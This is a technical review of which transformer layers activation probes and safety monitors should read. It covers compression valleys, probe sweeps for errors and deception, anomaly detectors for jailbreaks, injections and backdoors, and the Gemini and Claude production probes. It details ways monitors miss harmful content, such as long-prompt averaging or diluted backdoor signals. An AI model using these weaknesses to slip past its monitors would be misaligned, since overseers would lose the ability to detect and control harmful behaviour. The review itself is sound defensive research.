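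Skean and colleagues then used each layer's activations as embeddings in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat. In Pythia 410M, a small model, curvature and two of the invariance measures tracked task performance especially closely.

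Pythia's prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. It dropped much less in BERT, which reads a whole text at once instead of left to right, and in Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. Intermediate layers outperformed the last layer in all three models, so good middle-layer embeddings don't require a sharp drop in entropy.

The training objective seems to matter more than whether the data are text or images. In four vision transformers that do not predict image patches in sequence, ImageNet probes worked best towards the final layers. In AIM, which predicts each patch from the previous ones, entropy dipped in the middle layers and probes worked best there.

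### How one token creates a compression valley

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traced this dip, called the compression valley, to massive activations. In an early layer, the MLP adds a very large vector to the first token, usually a special marker that opens every prompt. The first token then accounts for nearly all the squared length in the matrix, so one direction dominates and the entropy falls. Towards the end of the network, the other tokens' vectors grow and the entropy rises again.

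The proof compares the first token with everything else. Let $M$ be the squared length of its vector $x_0$, $R$ the total squared length of the other vectors, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The squared length along the strongest direction, $\sigma_1^2$, is at least the squared length along the direction of $x_0$:

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\ne0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

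Dividing by the total, $M+R$, and writing $c=M/R$ shows that the strongest direction's share is at least $p=(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other directions, so with $r$ directions in all,

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

As the first token grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero. Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, and every vector except the first has length 1:

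| Length of the first token's vector | Share along the strongest direction | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.66 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 |

The entropy falls almost to zero even though the other 100 vectors are identical in all three rows. A monitor that reads any of those vectors would detect no difference.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models, including Pythia 410M and Llama 3 8B, on 7,500 school maths problems. They also checked three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on a single prompt. In every model, the valley appeared together with the massive activation. In the six models, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Gemma 7B reached the same imbalance differently, by starting with long vectors and shrinking all of them except the first token's.

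They then tested the cause by deleting what Llama 3 8B's first MLP adds to the first token. The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in several steps, and removing one step restored only part of the entropy.

### Three proposed phases

The massive activation also coincides with attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that these heads are effectively switched off, because the first token contributes almost nothing to what they pass on. From this they build an account of processing in three phases:

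| Phase | Approximate depth | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | Attention spreads widely and combines information across tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | One token dominates the matrix and many heads attend mainly to it |
| Refinement | 85–100% | Token lengths even out and heads focus on specific positions |

The boundaries vary. In some models, only the first layer belongs to the mixing phase.

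The best layer depended on how the researchers read the answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of linear probes peaked at 25–75% of the model's depth and then fell. When the researchers applied the model's own output layer to each intermediate activation, accuracy stayed roughly flat until about halfway and then rose. Part of this difference could come from the mismatch that also affected fixed heads in vision models, since the output layer is trained on final-layer activations. But training a separate linear map for each layer gave a similar pattern in the three models they checked. The middle layers evidently held information about the answer before the model turned it into a prediction.

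Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression itself helps the middle layers with embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail. The evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for what causes the valley. Prompt entropy can be low even when nothing is discarded, as the 101-token example shows, and BERT and Mamba have good intermediate layers without a deep valley. A result in Eliasof's *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) also counts against a close link between compression and performance. On multiple-choice questions, compression in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at about 11% of the model's depth, while the answers read from its intermediate layers were most accurate at about 74%.

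### What remains without the first token

The first token's vector depends on that token alone, so if every prompt opens with the same marker, the vector is identical across prompts and carries no information about the text. Leaving it out is therefore a good test of whether the valley involves the tokens a monitor would read.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled token activations from many texts at a middle layer and calculated how much of the variance lay along the strongest direction. Excluding the first position cut this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. The first token therefore caused nearly all of the apparent collapse in Llama. Qwen may have massive activations at other positions, since earlier researchers had found such activations on punctuation and special tokens in various models. Pooled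 variance differs from prompt entropy, so the result does not show exactly how much of each prompt's valley would remain without the first token.

Eliasof tried to remove the influence of length in 14 models by subtracting the average token vector from every token in a prompt and then scaling the results to length one. The effective rank still reached its minimum between the first and last layers in 91% of cases, compared with nearly 100% without the scaling. The first token could still be the cause, because the average is subtracted before the scaling. In the 101-token example with a first token of length 1,000, the average vector has a length of about 10. Subtracting it shifts every other token ten times its own length in the same direction. These tokens are almost identical after scaling, although their original vectors were perpendicular.

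The same arithmetic can make a monitor unreliable if it averages representations over a whole prompt. In the example, the first token contributes about 10 to the length of the average, while all the other tokens together contribute about 0.1. The cosine similarity between two prompts would therefore be almost exactly 1, regardless of their content. Leaving out the first token avoids the problem, and a linear probe can correct for that token's constant contribution by adjusting its offset.

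When a dominant direction remains in a layer's activations, a high reconstruction score can hide large losses. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders that reproduced 99.96% of the variance in Qwen's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the strongest direction. A detector that reads such a reconstruction could miss a useful signal that is still present in the original layer.

### Comparing prompts instead of tokens

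Most monitors have to distinguish one prompt or answer from another, so spread across inputs matters more than spread across tokens. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured this in five models with 32 layers each. They took the last token's activation from 10,000 passages at a time and estimated the intrinsic dimension of these activations, which is the number of independent ways nearby activations vary.

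The estimator compares a point's distances to near and slightly farther neighbors. If points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the distance needed to include twice as many neighbors grows by a factor of about $2^{1/d}$. On a line the distance doubles, but in ten dimensions it grows by about 7%.

In most of the models, intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and stayed high until about layer 20, a range that overlaps with the depths where prompt entropy is usually low. Representations of different passages can therefore become more varied in the middle layers even while one token dominates each passage's matrix. The peak in intrinsic dimension was absent in an untrained model and much lower on shuffled text, so it seems to reflect learned processing of language.

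Cheng and colleagues also found that around the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length and its individual words, but reached nearly their best accuracy on grammar and meaning. Accuracy on individual words often rose again in later layers, so the network had kept this information, either in the last token in a form the probe could not use, or in earlier tokens that attention could read.

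Linear probes for toxicity and for the sentiment of film reviews also reached nearly full accuracy around the peak and stayed accurate in later layers, so moving a monitor for either property from the last layer to the middle would gain little. There is more reason to monitor the middle layers for properties that the model stops using as it prepares its prediction. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) likewise places a shift from abstraction to next-token prediction after the peak.

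### Neural collapse in the last layer

In a language model, neural collapse would mean that all contexts followed by the same token have nearly the same final activation. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of models and found that the properties of neural collapse emerge as models get larger and train longer. Models with more collapse also tended to generalize better, even among models of the same size.

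Contexts that predict the same next word tend to have similar representations, but they don't collapse completely. Two contexts that both continue with "dog" may need different probabilities for "cat", and one activation cannot produce both. Contexts can also stay distinct when the prediction is the same, as in Nikolaou and colleagues' test with the quick brown fox.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the last layer's effective rank across many texts as training progressed. It fell early in training, grew two- to threefold and then fell again. In a simplified model, the second fall required both unequal token frequencies and fewer dimensions than tokens, conditions that language models normally meet.

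They also tested whether the directions with the most variance hold the useful information. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, after they removed or kept only the ten strongest directions:

| Model | All directions | Top ten removed | Only top ten kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% |
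| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

Removing the directions of highest variance barely changed accuracy, while keeping only those directions reduced it to chance or below. A detector that keeps only these directions could therefore discard most of what the model uses, even if the layer has lost no information.

### How post-training changes the geometry

After learning to predict text, most models are trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed one 8-billion-parameter model through three stages of this further training. The last layer's effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimization, which trains it to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. The rank fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In that stage, the model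 became better at solving competition maths problems within 16 attempts but worse within 256, which suggests that its answers became less varied. The study did not test whether a monitor lost any signal.

Other kinds of fine-tuning also had mixed effects. Skean and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in a Qwen model after extra maths training that included step-by-step reasoning. Entropy also rose in a version of Llama 3 adapted for text embeddings with unsupervised training, but it fell in a version that also had supervised training.

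Post-training can also change a signal's direction without changing overall compression. *GRRR* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of a model's weight matrices almost unchanged. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, but not in which directions. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning added many new features and dropped many old ones, while reinforcement learning largely kept the original set. A probe fitted before supervised fine-tuning may therefore fail afterwards because the signal lies in a different direction, even if the layer still holds it.

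## Layer-by-layer comparisons of probes in language models

Comparing probes across layers directly tests whether a monitor can read a given signal at each depth. In language models, the best layer for probing is usually in the middle or later part of the network and rarely the last. It varies with the model, the dataset and the property being detected, and many comparisons are too noisy, or use tasks that are too easy, to locate it precisely. For one signal, probes did poorly at every layer in some models.

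### What a probe adds to output confidence

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a high loss means a bad prediction. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict this loss from a model's activations. The model's top probability already predicts its loss fairly well, and a monitor can read that number from the output without a probe, so the probe's usefulness depends on how much it adds to that prediction.

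Partial correlation answers this by comparing only what is left of two quantities after removing what a third explains. Suppose a model is confident about two tokens and unsure about two others:

| Confidence | Loss | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Low | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Probe A has a correlation of 0.89 with the loss, and probe B only 0.45. But probe A merely repeats the confidence column. Subtract the average at each confidence level, and its scores are all zero. Probe B's leftover scores are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which match the leftover losses of −1, 1, −1 and 1 perfectly. A monitor that already has the confidence would gain nothing from A and a great deal from B. For a probe score $s$, a loss $\ell$ and one control $c$, the partial correlation is

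$$\rho_{s\ell\mid c}=\frac{r_{s\ell}-r_{sc}\,r_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ is an ordinary correlation. For probe B, $r_{sc}$ is zero and the result is 1.

Carmichael applies this to ranks and controls for the top probability and the length of the activation. A regression first predicts each token's loss from those two numbers. The probe then learns to tell tokens with a higher loss than predicted from tokens with a lower one, using text from Wikipedia. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the raw correlation between probe and loss was 0.514, and 0.289 remained after the controls. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 57.7% for 13 models.)

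The output also accounts for some of the remaining correlation. When Carmichael added the entropy of the output probabilities as a third control, GPT-2's partial correlation fell to 0.211. A layer-by-layer comparison without such controls may therefore mostly show which layer the model's confidence is easiest to read from.

### Whether the last layer lacks the remainder

Carmichael tested whether a monitor could get the rest of the signal from the last layer by training a small neural network to predict the loss from that layer's activations, then controlling for its predictions as well. In GPT-2, this cut the partial correlation at layer 8 from 0.288 to 0.140. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it cut the best layer's value from 0.255 to 0.137, and making the small network up to eight times wider did not change the result much. The middle-layer probe therefore picked up some signal that the tested last-layer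 predictors did not recover.

That doesn't show that the last layer had lost the signal, because the network and the probe had different training targets. The last-layer network learned to predict the whole loss, much of which confidence explains, while the middle-layer probe learned to predict only the part that confidence doesn't explain. When Carmichael fitted the same kind of linear probe at GPT-2's layer 11, the last of its twelve layers when counting from zero, the partial correlation was 0.282, almost as high as at layer 8. The two probes may not read exactly the same signal, but in this model a probe trained to predict the unexplained part does about as well at the last layer as in the middle.

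### Models with a weak signal at every layer

The most striking results come from the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text in broadly the same way. The table shows the partial correlation at each model's best layer, before and after the last-layer control.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Partial correlation | After last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
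| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The two models with 24 layers and 16 heads stayed near 0.10 at every depth, while the others peaked in the middle or later layers. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. Carmichael found a similar drop in the Llama family, from 0.286 in the 1B model to 0.091 in the 3B and 0.093 in the 8B. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B scored 0.313 with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B.

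Saved checkpoints show how the signal changed during training. After about 0.5 billion tokens, it was high in both Pythia-1B (0.315) and Pythia-1.4B (0.297), but by 34 billion tokens it had fallen below 0.15 in both. In the 1B model, it rose back to 0.246 by the end of training. In the 1.4B model, it rose to 0.214 at 134 billion tokens, then fell to 0.106 by the end, even though the final 1.4B model predicted text better than the final 1B model.

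If training did erase this signal in the 1.4B model, it did so throughout the network, not only in the late layers, so moving the monitor to an earlier layer would not have helped.

### How far to trust the collapse

Some of Carmichael's own results show that a probe can miss a signal that exists, although the paper describes the signal as erased. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes trained on web text scored −0.029, while a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same web text. The model therefore contained a readable direction that training on web text had not found. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the signal looked weak (about 0.15) until the probe was trained on several hundred thousand tokens, which raised the score to 0.215. The weak result had looked reliable because it varied little between repeated runs.

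The collapsed models had more than enough data by that standard. Carmichael also tried nonlinear probes on them, which raised Pythia-1.4B from 0.129 to 0.172 on separate test text. That is close to the linear probe's 0.174 for Gemma 3 1B, which the paper counts as having kept the signal. The boundary between healthy and collapsed models is therefore less sharp than it appears in the Pythia table.

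The role of architecture is also uncertain. The two lowest-scoring models are the only Pythia sizes with 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and head count. Their matching architecture could be a coincidence. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, two have the same layer and head counts (the other pair is the 2.8B and 6.9B models), so if architecture had no effect, the two lowest scores would still fall on a matching pair 7% of the time.

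One independent researcher did the study and published the code. Some of the figures have changed a lot between versions. In the largest GPT-2 model, the signal left after the last-layer control fell from 0.174 to 0.084, which no longer supports the earlier claim that larger GPT-2 models discard more of the signal at the output. The difference between model families was significant in the earlier version but now has a p-value of 0.053.

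The practical gain is small so far. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and let the probe and the confidence score each flag 10% of tokens. In GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 10.8% of all errors, compared with 8.1% if random flagging had replaced the probe. When each flagged 20%, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. On fluent false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models, so predicting a token's loss is evidently quite different from recognizing a plausible falsehood.

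### Sweeps for hallucination

Studies of hallucination usually ask a model factual questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and train a probe to predict the mark. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models with 500 trivia questions in *Detection Without Correction*. The table lists the best depth for probing activations taken just before the model began its answer. It also lists each probe's best AUROC over the first few positions of the answer, alongside the AUROC of the model's average confidence in the answer's tokens.

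| Model | Best depth | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Peak depth does not consistently increase with model size, since Pythia-6.9B is an exception. Pythia-410M's peak at 0% depth is hard to believe because the probe there reads the last token's embedding, which contains nothing about the rest of the question. Roy and colleagues warn that this result may be an artifact of how they extracted the activations.

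The small models also produced few correct answers for the probes to learn from. GPT-2 Small answered about 13% of the questions correctly, or roughly 66 of 500. With so few, an AUROC near 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.04, which makes it hard to tell a real peak from chance variation.

The confidence score outperformed the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Pythia-1.4B had the best probe of the seven models, although Carmichael found almost no signal in that model beyond confidence. The two studies' probes had different targets, but their results are compatible if the hallucination probe mostly detected confidence. A probe has the advantage of being able to raise an alarm before the answer begins, whereas the confidence score requires the answer's tokens.

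Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) had far more data in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, with 6,473 to 10,000 training questions per dataset and 1,000 more for choosing the layer. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school maths and medical exam questions. The median best depth was 68% in the 0.6B model, 69% in the 8B and 89% in the 32B for activations taken after the answer, and 68%, 69% and 83% for activations taken before it.

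Each of these medians comes from only three datasets, and the best depth varied as much between datasets as between models. The median best depth after the answer was 68% for trivia, 69% for maths and 89% for medicine. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end instead. Counted this way, the best layer was typically 7 to 11 layers before the last in all three models, even though the largest has more than twice as many layers as the smallest.

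Their main method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with the probe, leaving the model unchanged. For Qwen3-32B on trivia, this raised AUROC from 0.755 with an ordinary linear probe to 0.868. The added vectors changed the activations, so the gain doesn't prove that the signal was already present at the probed layer. But the same frozen model can evidently produce a much more readable signal than the ordinary probe found.

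The choice of layer may matter less than the choice of training questions. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 12B using two of the datasets and tested it on the third, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. An operator whose users ask about medicine gains little from knowing which layer best predicts errors in trivia if the probe fails on medical questions.

Probes can also work very late in the network. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, placed their probes at 95% depth by default because they believed late layers hold more abstract meaning. In detecting invented names, dates and citations in long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.902 and a nonlinear one 0.953. The paper lists the same values under accuracy, so one of the two columns is probably a mistake. Liang and Wang also propose an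 automatic search that tries a few layers, models how performance varies with depth and uses that model to pick the next layer to try.

These studies offer little support for the idea that late layers lose the signal for errors. The best layers for probing the larger Qwen models are late, though usually not the last. The best layer also varies by task within one model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Carmichael found it at 61% depth for token loss, while Roy and colleagues found it at 85% for trivia errors.

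### Near-perfect scores for deception

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested a deception probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the last five words from each of 306 true statements and presented the rest as the start of the model's reply. A system prompt told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The probe used only activations from the reply, whose words were identical in both versions, and scored them by their position along the line between the average honest and average deceptive activations.

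AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly 1 at layers 12 and 13. Bajwa and Poesio picked layer 12 because their rule was to use the earliest layer with the highest score. But the sweep used only about 245 of the facts, and a single honest example that scores above every deceptive one lowers the AUROC by 1/245, or 0.004. One example could therefore account for the whole difference between the best and worst layers in this range.

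Probes at every layer do so well on this test that it can't rank the layers, which may still differ greatly on harder cases. The task was easy partly because the system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive". Attention can carry a trace of that word into every later token, so the probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

Results on new data are consistent with this. In one test set, the honest and deceptive versions again differed only in the system prompt, and the best probe reached 0.992. In another, called Roleplaying, the model played a character with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers had different words. The best of five probes reached only 0.706 on that set. Bajwa and Poesio did not repeat the sweep on Roleplaying, so their results don't show whether layer 12 was a good choice for it.

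In earlier work on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research read layer 22 of 80, about 28% of the way through. Their probe was also trained on instructed pairs and scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. This shows that an early layer can support a detector that transfers to new situations, at least in a large model, but not that a later layer would have been worse.

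Bajwa and Poesio also found that probes worked best at layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and at layer 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex properties become readable later in the network. That may be true, but their rule for breaking ties exaggerates the gap between the best layers. Layer 20 was also nearly perfect for deception, so a designer who wanted one layer for all three monitors could have used it with almost no measured loss in performance.

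For deception probes, other design choices may matter more than depth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than the choice of layer. The best probe also differed by type of deception. Using a single better probe for all types raised AUROC by 0.032, while selecting the best probe for each type after seeing the results raised it by 0.108.

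### Anomalies without labelled examples

All these probes need examples of what they should catch. *D²HScore* (2025), a label-free method for detecting hallucinations from activations across layers, describes this as a weakness of supervised probes, which can fail on new types of error. An unsupervised detector, like the distance scores for images, needs only normal data.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built such a detector from 200 normal prompts. It looks at how much each layer changes the last token's vector before the model begins to answer:

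$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$$

Each layer's score is a simplified Mahalanobis distance for this difference. It uses the normal mean and standard deviation of each entry but ignores correlations between entries. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the scores of all layers into one number, accounting for correlations between layers.

Min and colleagues tested this on four models and three kinds of attack, which tended to stand out at different depths:

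| Attack | Where the anomaly was largest |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its safety training | Early layers |
| Prompt injections, instructions hidden in content the model processes | Middle layers |
| Backdoors, bad behavior planted in training and set off by a trigger | Middle layers in Llama-3, late layers in Gemma-2 and Qwen |

They call the evidence for this pattern preliminary. If the pattern holds, a monitor that reads only one layer will be poorly suited to detecting at least one of these attacks, and an early layer would be the wrong choice for some backdoors.

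The combined detector caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-playing jailbreaks and all injections of plain-text instructions. It caught as few as 43% of code injections hidden among ordinary code, where they stand out less. In the backdoor tests, it also flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of normal prompts, which is above the 10% target and far too many for a monitor that blocks every flagged prompt.

As in image models, combining layers can also weaken a strong signal. For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a single late layer had an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined detector missed 10% of the attacks. Suppose the model's 48 layers gave independent scores and one layer scored five standard deviations above normal. The combined distance would rise from about 6.9 to 8.5, an increase of only 2.3 of its own standard deviations. A designer who knew about the attack would pick the late layer, but an unsupervised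 detector is meant to catch attacks that nobody has described.

The detector also flagged harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, 27% of them in Llama-3 and 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. Min and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content. A simpler explanation is that few of the 200 normal prompts were about such topics. The detector measures unfamiliarity, so it might also flag prompts on unusual but innocent topics.

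The way a detector combines token vectors can matter as much as the layer it reads. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that averaging a text's token vectors can hide an anomaly. If a normal text has token values of −1 and +1 and an anomalous one has 0 and 0, both averages are 0, so a distance score based on the averages can't separate them. *AP-OOD* instead learns how to weight the tokens.

Few sweeps of this kind exist yet for language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier safety work on OOD detection dealt almost entirely with jailbreaks and backdoors. It finds that OOD detection is a useful complement to existing safety monitors on a wider range of failures. *TrustMix* (2026), which covers deep pretrained models more generally, got a better OOD signal by averaging Mahalanobis distance over several blocks than by using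 the last layer alone.

### How a sweep can pick the wrong layer

Choosing a layer on the test data can inflate its score considerably. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of the 32 scores will be about 0.78 on average, and the layer that achieves it will be random. In practice, neighboring layers have similar errors, so the inflation is smaller, but a sharp peak in a single sweep is still weak evidence that the layer is better than the others.

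Mrykhin and Malykh avoid this by choosing the layer on separate validation questions. Carmichael chose layers on validation text and then checked them on test text. The scores differed by 4.3% on average, and the models ranked in the same order. Roy and colleagues instead report the best layer and the best position from the same 500 questions. This selection favored their probes, but the probes still performed worse than confidence in the larger models.

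Separating the data cleanly doesn't help if the labels correlate with an easier cue. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a sycophantic reply repeats the user's claim. They included honest agreements among the counterexamples so that repetition alone would not identify sycophancy, but these made up only 29% of the counterexamples. A probe that detected only repetition would correctly order at least 71% of the pairs, and they did not test for this shortcut. A sweep on such data may select the layer where repetition is easiest to detect. The remedy is to run the sweep on examples where the cue does not predict the property, then test the chosen layer on a third set.

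Even a careful ranking is unstable when it rests on too few labels. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes on four models to recognize 16 kinds of task, using 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. The order in which the categories became readable depended heavily on how the activations were scaled. The order from the default method, which standardizes each entry, had a rank correlation of 0.287 with the order from raw activations and 0.101 with the order from vectors scaled to length one. Bouwens therefore reports only broad differences between early, middle and late layers.

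Most of these sweeps don't support much more precision than that. In all but one of the models in the earlier version of Carmichael's study, the three best layers differed by less than 0.015, so a neighboring layer would have worked about as well. A designer can also use several layers. The probes for sabotage and deception in *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, read six fixed layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

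## Which layers production monitors read

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described probes that monitor their commercial language models. Google's probe for Gemini reads one layer in the middle of the model, while Anthropic's probe for Claude reads every layer. Both designs can work, and published tests suggest that how a monitor combines tokens and how many labelled examples it learns from can matter as much as which layers it reads.

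### One middle layer in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared several cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them read the same layer, so the choice of layer does not explain the large differences between them.

Long prompts caused the worst failures. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averages its token scores can miss such a request. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and each of 100 harmful tokens scores +10. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is +0.1, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, even though the harmful tokens still score +10.

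The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests instead slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},\qquad \text{score}=\max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe computes from that token's activation. The table compares this probe with others on long prompts.

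| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any single window can trigger one. If each of a million windows had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, 63% of ordinary prompts of that length would raise an alarm. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

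The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower overall error than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

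### Every layer in Claude

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each token $t$, the probe joins the activations $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers into one long vector and takes a weighted sum:

$$z_t=w^\top\big[h_t^{(1)};\dots;h_t^{(L)}\big]+b=b+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell^\top h_t^{(\ell)}$$

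During training, the probe averages $z_t$ over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token cannot get a whole conversation flagged as harmful. The training loss also gives most weight to the positions where the probe scores harm highest. Each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, so equal weights would train the probe to flag that opening. In use, the probe keeps a running average and can stop the model partway through an answer.

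Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract harmful information. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The all-layer probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than one about a third that size.

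This is good evidence for reading more layers, but it doesn't show that the late layers lack something the early ones hold. The layers may instead make different errors, which partly cancel when the probe combines the layers, as in layer fusion for images. A linear probe can also subtract one layer from another. Suppose an early layer holds only a number $T$ for the topic, which varies widely between prompts, and a later layer holds $T+0.1s$, where $s$ indicates harm. A probe on the later layer alone mostly picks up the topic, but a probe on both layers can subtract $T$ and recover $s$ exactly, even though the early layer contains no sign of harm.

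Anthropic's production system begins with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. These figures describe the combined system, so they provide little evidence about the choice of layers.

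### The cost of one layer or all

A linear probe needs two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, reading one layer takes $2d$ operations and reading all of them takes $2Ld$. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 46 layers of width 4,096:

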